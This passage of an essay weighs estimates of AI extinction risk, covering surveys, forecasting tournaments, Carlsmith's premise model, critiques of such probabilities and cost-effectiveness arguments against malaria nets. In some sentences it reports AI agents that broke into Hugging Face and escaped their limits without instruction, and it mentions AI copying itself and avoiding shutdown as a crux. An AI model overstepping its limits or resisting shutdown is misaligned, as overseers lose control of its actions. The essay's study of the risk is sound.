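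The respondents also disagreed about what they were predicting. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that disempowerment might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Reporting the result as a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies would therefore be wrong.

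Survey estimates depend largely on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted Grace and colleagues' question for an audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. That is about ten times the AI researchers' estimate and twice that of people who work on the problem for a living. Some of the gap may be due to slight differences in the question and to the great advances in AI since 2023, but the audience had also chosen to come.

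### The tournament

Forecasting tournaments give people more time to think than surveys do, and a reason to be accurate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. They wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and could win prizes for good explanations.

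Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. In theory, careful people all move towards the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth yourself. The method matched ordinary scoring in some tests, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it also rewards anyone who simply knows how the others tend to think.

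| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, from the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores | 0.088% | 0.24% |

The tournament's extinction question did not cover one of the outcomes people fear most, in which AI takes permanent control but keeps, say, a billion people alive. Carlsmith would call that an existential catastrophe, and so would most people who answered Grace and colleagues' question. The specialists' 3 per cent and the survey's 5 per cent are therefore estimates of different events.

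The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were less worried than the rest. If this skill carries over to predicting events, that is a reason to trust the lower estimates. However, Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another. Also, the top fifth of the AI specialists was only five people.

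### Why debate did not close the gap

The organisers hoped the two sides would persuade each other, but after four months neither had moved much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing the same evidence rationally. They explain it by saying that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The most worried participants fit this description. Their long-range forecasts were extreme but their short-range forecasts were not, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

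In April and May 2023 some of the same researchers tried again with 22 people chosen for their opposing views on AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

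Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely, giving about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically important thinking work.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But even a top crux would be expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is partly the kind of demonstration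 the sceptics wanted, because the agents escaped their limits without being told to.

The deeper disagreement was about how fast the world changes. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, and their median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The concerned group started from the observation that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached a new continent. The two groups' estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, compared with 40 per cent for the concerned group. Many of the sceptics were far from confident that AI would turn out well, and regarded even their own low estimates for this century as worryingly high.

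One reader of the results argued that if a complicated argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This objection would be strong if their records covered questions like this one, but superforecasters earned their reputation mostly by forecasting politics and economics a year or so ahead, and their record on AI since 2022 has been poor.

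### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities to get his figure of about 5 per cent, one for each premise, assuming the earlier premises are true. The table lists them and shows how the result changes if a reader lowers or raises each of the first five by ten percentage points.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and has power-conferring skills | 65% | 55% | 75% |
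| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses its power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

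Nobody can reliably say whether the chance that safe AI is much harder to build is 40 or 50 per cent. Yet small changes to several such probabilities, all in the same direction, make the highest final estimate nearly seven times the lowest. Carlsmith says readers should hold the numbers "very lightly" and offers them mainly to help locate disagreements.

If a reader considers the first two premises in the table settled, given the AI agents of 2026, and changes nothing else, the estimate becomes 9.9 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, the reader would have to cut one of the next three probabilities to about a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, for example by lowering the chance that safe systems are much harder to build from 40 per cent to 4.

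Some of those who fear AI most think this method gives answers that are too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but called that number "much too low". Yudkowsky had already named the supposed error the multiple-stage fallacy. A writer can make any event look very unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a middling probability.

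The mistake is easiest to see when one hidden fact affects several steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance if control is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. But the true probability of all three is 36.5 per cent, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. The results differ because once one step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the next step much more likely.

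Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because each of the six probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. In practice this is difficult, because someone in 2021 has to imagine a world in which dangerous AI is already doing a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and then judge how likely people in that world are to stop it. Carlsmith lists this difficulty as one possible source of bias.

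In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter raised the fallacy that Yudkowsky describes and worried that effective altruists had a record of publishing estimates that were too low. Carlsmith replied that assessing a claim without splitting it into premises is also risky, because it can hide how many separate things must be true for the claim to hold. Psychologists have long known that people find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. Splitting a claim into premises guards against that error but can still lead to the fallacy the commenter raised.

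Reasonable-looking numbers can also give a very high or a very low estimate of risk, depending on whether the writer treats catastrophe or safety as the outcome with many requirements. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland complained that Carlsmith asks what must happen for catastrophe to occur, when he could have asked what must happen for humanity to reach lasting safety. Suppose safety requires five things, such as finding a way to control advanced AI and getting every leading company to use it. If each has an 80 per cent chance, given the others, humanity reaches safety only 33 per cent of the time. The risk is then 67 per cent if every other outcome counts as a disaster, though humanity might avoid disaster without ever reaching lasting safety.

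The overall estimate also depends on how we summarise the wide uncertainty about each step. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, let the probabilities vary over a broad range and reached a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent, and argued that averages are misleading here. Suppose, though, that the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 30 per cent. The middle value is 1 per cent, but the average is 10.4 per cent. Someone who doesn't know which figure is true faces the average risk, nearly all of which comes from the 30 per cent case. Bates's argument helps explain why most people may be right to feel fairly safe, but it gives too little weight to the chance that they are wrong.

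### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these estimates. A forecaster can justify an estimate to a doubter with similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is available for extinction by AI.

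Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of millions of similar drivers, but no comparable set of cases exists for superintelligence. The blogger titotal concludes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny number that described only present technology.

Theory can sometimes be used to estimate a risk when there are no past cases to count. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. They can also calculate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find no similar basis for estimating the risk from AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain,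 but even if that is right, we can't infer from it whether people will keep control of such an AI.

A forecaster's good record on other subjects does little to make their estimate of AI catastrophe credible. Few people would believe a prediction that aliens will land next year, even from someone who had called many elections correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a mathematical reason why ordinary scoring can't identify people who are good at estimating small risks.

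They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with all probabilities from 0 to 1 equally common. One always reports the true figure. The other reports 1 per cent whenever the true figure is lower, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and even then the average difference in score is tiny. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this rule, the expected difference per event is roughly *ε*², where *ε* is the 1 per cent floor. Luck makes scores vary far more than that. Averaging over *N* events shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√*N*, so the better forecaster reliably comes out ahead only after around 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

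Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue that people who go into AI research tend to think AI is powerful, and that the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, but only a trivial one to anyone who exaggerates a small risk. They accept that other biases might push estimates down, but leave those aside because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, and that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't base such restrictions on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

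Their argument is convincing against anyone who presents 5 or 25 per cent as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. If no track record could distinguish a forecaster who correctly puts the risk at one in a million from one who exaggerates it, then no track record supports the one-in-a-million estimate either. Deciding who has to justify a restriction doesn't change what the AI will do. A government that declines to name a number still has to decide whether to allow a dangerous-looking project, and allowing it makes sense only if the risk is low enough to accept.

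Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend action. They want policies that make sense over a range of risks and do good even if the danger is negligible. A reader replied that such policies should also do good if the danger is high, since uncertainty leaves both possibilities open. The reader singled out Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no reference class or tested theory to support it.

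Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, answered them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people track who has been right about AI progress, and that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and other kinds of advice. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but proposes tools that express uncertainty without a single probability. Either approach is better than averaging estimates of 0.38 and 25 per cent and treating the result as knowledge.

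### What can be scored

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests. These come up often enough for forecasters to build a record, and the 2022 tournament included several. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the participants' forecasts.

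Nearly everyone had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
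| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters did better on some forecasts about climate technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, specialists expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Assuming that the world changes slowly helped the superforecasters on hydrogen but hurt their forecasts on AI. Individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

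These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who did want to use the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the specialists', because the specialists were closer on AI. But the four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, since all four questions depended largely on the rapid improvement of language models.

Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a newer set of forecasts covering 18 months and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been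 more bullish than most, predicted that AI systems would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

In this case, discounting company leaders' predictions of fast progress would have made a forecast less accurate. A sceptic might reasonably have discounted them anyway, because the leaders have an obvious interest in predicting fast progress.

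The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also now expects advanced AI sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Before the update, the highest chance any of them gave of this happening before 2029 was 50 per cent. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. The update is itself a forecast, much of which can be scored at the end of 2027.

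### Whether being wrong about progress means being wrong about extinction

The probability that AI causes extinction by a given date is the chance that powerful enough AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Failed forecasts about benchmarks and revenue are direct evidence only about when such AI will arrive.

Differing expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement about its risk. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median probability of 0.225 per cent for extinction by AI by 2100. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, they raised it to 1 per cent. Specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, which was still six times as high as the superforecasters' estimate. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project already thought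 powerful AI had a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. Raising that to certainty, and changing nothing else, would lift their risk estimate only from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent.

Grace and colleagues' respondents also treated when AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be as separate questions. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimates of the probability of extinction did not change. At the 2026 summit, people who expected AI to arrive sooner tended to fear it more, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over dates accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in their estimates of the risk.

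The speed of AI progress is still indirectly relevant to the risk of catastrophe. The sceptics thought catastrophe unlikely partly because the world usually changes slowly enough for people to notice a danger and respond. AI progress has repeatedly contradicted that expectation, and faster progress leaves less time to find safeguards or pass laws. This should make sceptics less confident if they were counting on many decades to prepare, but not if they think that an AI would have no motive to kill everyone or that killing the last isolated communities would be too hard.

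The forecasting record doesn't support the pessimists either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk, though this is a weak test because many of those questions had nothing to do with AI. A reader who responded to the benchmark results by switching entirely from the superforecasters' estimate to the specialists' would raise the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.38 to 3 per cent. That is a large increase, but 3 per cent is still far below the estimates of the most alarmed.

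The next large group of tournament questions, and most of the cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues collected, will have answers in 2030. Those answers should help show whose judgement on AI to trust over several years. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI that outperforms the best human researchers will have arrived about three years before then.

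## Whether reducing the risk is worth the money

Funders can't wait until 2030 to decide how much to spend on lowering the risk of AI catastrophe. As well as the probability of a catastrophe, they need to know how far a given sum would lower it and what else the money could buy.

### The case from the size of the future

The best-known argument for spending multiplies a tiny reduction in the risk by the immense number of lives that could follow. In Bostrom's version, 10¹⁶ lives are still to come, so lowering the chance of extinction by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred million lives. In the podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert summarise a 2021 paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that compares a reduction of this size with malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the reduction saves far more lives in expectation than even the most effective work on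 present-day problems.

Bostrom's total assumes that humanity will last a billion years if it survives the present danger. Thorstad drops that assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023) and finds that the argument for spending gets no stronger as the world gets more dangerous, and often gets weaker.

### Thorstad's calculation

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. People survive this century with probability 1 − *r*, this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then:

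*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* · *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later ones, which adds up to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives a gain of *f* · *v*. The *r* cancels because a higher risk gives the project more danger to remove but also makes a long future less likely. If *r* is 20 per cent and *f* is 1 per cent, the project lowers the risk from 20 to 19.8 per cent and gains 0.01*v*. The gain would be the same if *r* were 2 per cent.

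On the population assumptions in Bostrom's example, *v* is a billion lives. With a constant risk of 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth five billion lives instead of 10¹⁶, and his 10⁻⁸ cut in risk saves 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

Pessimism weakens the case further if, as a pessimist might object, spending lowers the risk by percentage points rather than by a fraction. Taking one point off the risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2 per cent but only 0.05*v* when it is 20 per cent. Even a project that somehow cut a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only about 0.56*v*.

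Reducing the risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable. The 1 per cent cut gains 0.45*v* if value grows with the square of time, and about 6*v* if it grows with the cube. Value would grow with the cube of time if people spread through space at a steady speed in all directions. Thorstad urges caution about assuming such growth, because demographers expect the population to shrink and the expansion would have to begin soon.

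Even 0.01*v* is a lot, because one per cent of a century is a year of life for everybody on Earth. A project that achieved this for $100 billion would be a bargain. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be quite valuable and denies only that its value is astronomical. His result matters most for projects with tiny effects. If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting the risk by one part in a trillion saves a hundredth of a life on average.

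### Whether the danger is temporary

The easiest way to restore a very large value is to assume that the danger will soon pass. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is still 20 per cent this century but falls to 0.1 per cent in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by the same 1 per cent raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 2*v*, two hundred times as much as before.

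The table applies Thorstad's formula to the 1 per cent cut, with a risk of 20 per cent a century until the danger passes.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.2*v* | 2*v* | 20*v* |
| 2 centuries | 0.16*v* | 1.6*v* | 16*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.09*v* | 0.83*v* | 8.2*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.04*v* | 0.28*v* | 2.7*v* |
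| 20 centuries | 0.01*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.3*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |

So the risk has to fall soon, and to almost nothing. A risk of 0.1 per cent a century is roughly the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on natural risks alone. To reduce the total risk to that level, people would have to remove nearly all the risk they create themselves, while having far more powerful technology than they do now.

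Sagan hoped that wisdom would catch up with technology, and Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* develops this idea by predicting that humanity will grow in virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this prediction lacks detail. A world government would protect twenty times as many people as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as China or India. It might therefore care up to twenty times as much about extinction as such countries do, but the risk has to fall by a factor of 200.

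Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as societies grow richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but points out that Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of the risk. The dangers that worry pessimists most, AI and engineered pathogens, come from new technology instead. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since equipment that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Even if spending more on safety would be best for everyone, each country would rather let the others pay.

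Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, out of a total of one in six. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably take over a colony on Mars too.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the reason that matters most for AI, which is that superintelligence might end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument. The risk of an asteroid strike recurs, but the arrival of superintelligence is more like a single trial. If superintelligence proves impossible, or people survive its arrival, that danger is over, and a benign superintelligence might remove the other dangers too. Carl Shulman, in comments included in the forum's entry *Duration of the time of perils*, suggests that well-behaved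 AI could block misaligned AI and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

The reply is right that a constant *r* is a poor model of AI risk. But if many companies and governments can build a superintelligence, each new one brings another chance of catastrophe unless somebody stops them from building it. The argument therefore depends on an authority strong enough to police everyone for ever. Such an authority might be benign, but a bad one would itself be an existential disaster.

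A funder doesn't have to be sure that the danger is temporary to value the 1 per cent cut highly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk drops to 0.1 per cent after this century and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. The cut then gains about 0.21*v*, twenty times Thorstad's figure for a constant risk. This is a sensible use of a modest probability, but the same arithmetic also produces large gains from absurdly small ones. A one-in-a-million chance that survival leads to a future worth a billion centuries adds 2*v*, as much as certainty that the risk will drop to 0.1 per cent after this century.

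### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magic to give you a quadrillion years of happy life. You put the chance of this at one in a trillion. The expected gain is a thousand happy years, which is worth much more than a wallet, so you should apparently hand it over. If you become more doubtful, the stranger can promise more.

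Nearly everyone thinks you should keep the wallet, but it is hard to say which rule to follow instead. Under a rule of ignoring every probability below one in a million, someone facing a million independent dangers, each just below that threshold, would ignore them all, even though at least one will probably happen.

Comparing donations to reduce AI risk with handing a wallet to a mugger is unfair if the risk is anywhere near 5 per cent. A single donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is tiny, as is a single voter's chance of deciding an election, but donations can add up as votes do. A hundred million people giving $4,000 each would raise $400 billion, which could pay for a programme with a real chance of preventing a disaster, whereas a hundred million people giving their wallets to muggers would almost certainly get nothing. The objection does apply to funders who can't describe any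 scale at which their projects would be likely to matter, and who rely on the size of the future to make up for it.

### Crary's moral objection

The philosopher Alice Crary rejects the calculation altogether. Her paper *The toxic ideology of longtermism* disputes that anyone can measure well-being from a detached "point of view of the universe" and add it up across continents and millennia. She thinks this method hides injustice, because a total of well-being leaves out an oppressed group's history and the institutions that keep it down, which people need to know to understand what is wrong with how the group is treated. She also considers it an empty question whether adding more happy people makes the world better, so she thinks calculations that depend on the answer have no basis.

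Crary also objects to the conclusions of these calculations. If only extinction threatens the trillions of people to come, a climate disaster that kills billions but leaves some survivors looks minor. Crary finds it callous even to ask whether global heating will "only" kill billions. She argues that the same reasoning could in principle justify letting millions die now for a slightly better chance of a long future, and that even longtermists who oppose such measures offer few safeguards against them.

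The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who inspired much of effective altruism, shares some of Crary's doubts about longtermism and favours a return to helping people now. He argues that lifting people out of poverty is about as likely as anything else to help if this is a turning point in history, and will have done good even if it isn't. Crary thinks this doesn't go far enough, because Singer keeps the detached method.

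Her objection is strong against anyone who treats present suffering as negligible. It is less helpful to a funder with a fixed budget, who has to compare unlike things somehow, even if only by instinct. It also doesn't apply to an argument that counts only people alive now.

### A case that needs no far future

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley apply the method American agencies use to decide whether a road barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost. Agencies estimate what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, partly from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If people will pay $1,300 each to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them will together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, so an agency values a life at $13 million. A programme that lowered the risk of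 death by one in 10,000 for 340 million people would save 34,000 lives in expectation and be worth $442 billion.

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and assume that the programme lowers the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. That saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest official value they cite, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years, because agencies give less weight to later benefits, and get $646 billion. The programme costs less than $400 billion. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone covers the cost.

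These assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are over twenty times the cost. Their argument also sets a sensible limit on spending, which the longtermist argument does not. On their cautious figures, a programme that cost $1 trillion for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States to fund alone.

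But the calculation shows little about AI in particular. Most of the money would go to protection against disease, including vaccines and monitoring waterways for new pathogens. That spending can be justified without any speculative forecast, since pandemics like Covid-19 happen about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, and Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the 0.1-point reduction in risk would come from that money.

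Their figures value a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe at $646 billion, so a $10 billion programme would be worth its cost if it reduced the probability by about one in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over a century is equivalent to about 1 per cent a decade, of which the programme would need to remove only one part in 700. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.05 per cent a decade, of which it would need to remove about a thirtieth. On either estimate, spending $10 billion is easy to defend if the work has any substantial effect.

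### Whether the money buys safety

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the people he calls "Doomers" had raised perhaps a billion dollars, and that none of the safety work they funded had led to "a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem".

People in the field largely agree about the core problem. The day before Marcus's article, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

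The best evidence against Marcus comes from the AI systems people already use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about later ones. Safety research deserves some of the credit. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI by having people compare pairs of results and rewarding the system for the kind they preferred. Companies later used versions of this method to turn raw language models into useful assistants.

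That result has been demonstrated and implemented, although it is not a solution for superintelligence. It came from researchers on company salaries, so it is better evidence of what safety research can do than of what donors have added. Eight months after Hubinger's favourable verdict, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Donations have more clearly paid for new knowledge. METR, which depends on donations, established how many agents took part in that break-in and what they seemed to be trying to achieve. Such knowledge lowers the risk only if developers or governments act on it.

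Marcus sets a higher standard than the economic argument requires, since a programme that must remove one part in 700 of the risk doesn't have to solve the whole problem. The effort so far has also been small. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* counts about 1,250 safety researchers worldwide in 2025, compared with more than 17,000 people at the leading AI companies. It also reports that some researchers doubt that most of this work leads to robust solutions.

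Supporters of the funding expect more effort to reduce the risk. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. This is an informed guess. Nobody has measured how much any grant has changed the probability of catastrophe, and as with Y2K, the absence of a disaster wouldn't show whether the money had prevented one. Marcus believes that talk of doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. If that speeds up dangerous work, some of the funding has increased the risk.

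### The comparison with malaria nets

Global health charities can show their results much more easily. On 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) promised another $3.5 billion to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. This brings its commitments for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion, including $2 billion for an expanded campaign against malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. One grant of $62.6 million pays for more than 16 million nets to protect over 27 million Nigerians, at a little over $2 a person.

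GiveWell has estimated that its best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $10 billion would save two million people. To save as many of the eight billion people now alive, on average, $10 billion of AI safety work would have to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 4,000. That is sixteen times the reduction needed to pass the American test, because the American government will spend millions of dollars to save one life, while a malaria charity needs only thousands.

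By this standard, whether the work is worth funding depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is 1 per cent a decade, as Ord's estimate implies, the work would have to remove about a fortieth of it, which is plausible for a field that is still small. If the risk is 0.05 per cent, as the superforecasters' median implies, the work would have to remove half of it, and a funder who cares only about people alive today should almost certainly buy nets instead. Counting future generations would reduce the share that the work has to remove, by an amount that depends on how long the danger lasts.

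The $10 billion might achieve less against malaria than this assumes, since Reid expects each further grant to be somewhat less cost-effective. Reid says Coefficient Giving made the new commitment because the couple behind the money, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, want to give faster, charities need time to expand, and more donors will probably arrive soon, so a dollar saves more lives now than later. These reasons don't imply that the foundation thinks nets are better than AI safety. But it clearly doesn't act as if the size of the future made malaria unimportant, since its three-year commitment to GiveWell's programmes is more than four times what Marcus thinks the "Doomers" have raised altogether.

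## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of extinction talk argue that it distracts from the harm AI already does through surveillance, discrimination, poor working conditions and the concentration of power in a few companies. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, they say, so concern about a hypothetical superintelligence leaves less of each for people whom AI is hurting now.

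### How the charge developed

On 31 March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They complained that the letter steered debate towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as worker exploitation and mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They agreed with the letter's proposal to watermark synthetic media, and they also wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. Their complaint was a little unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs.

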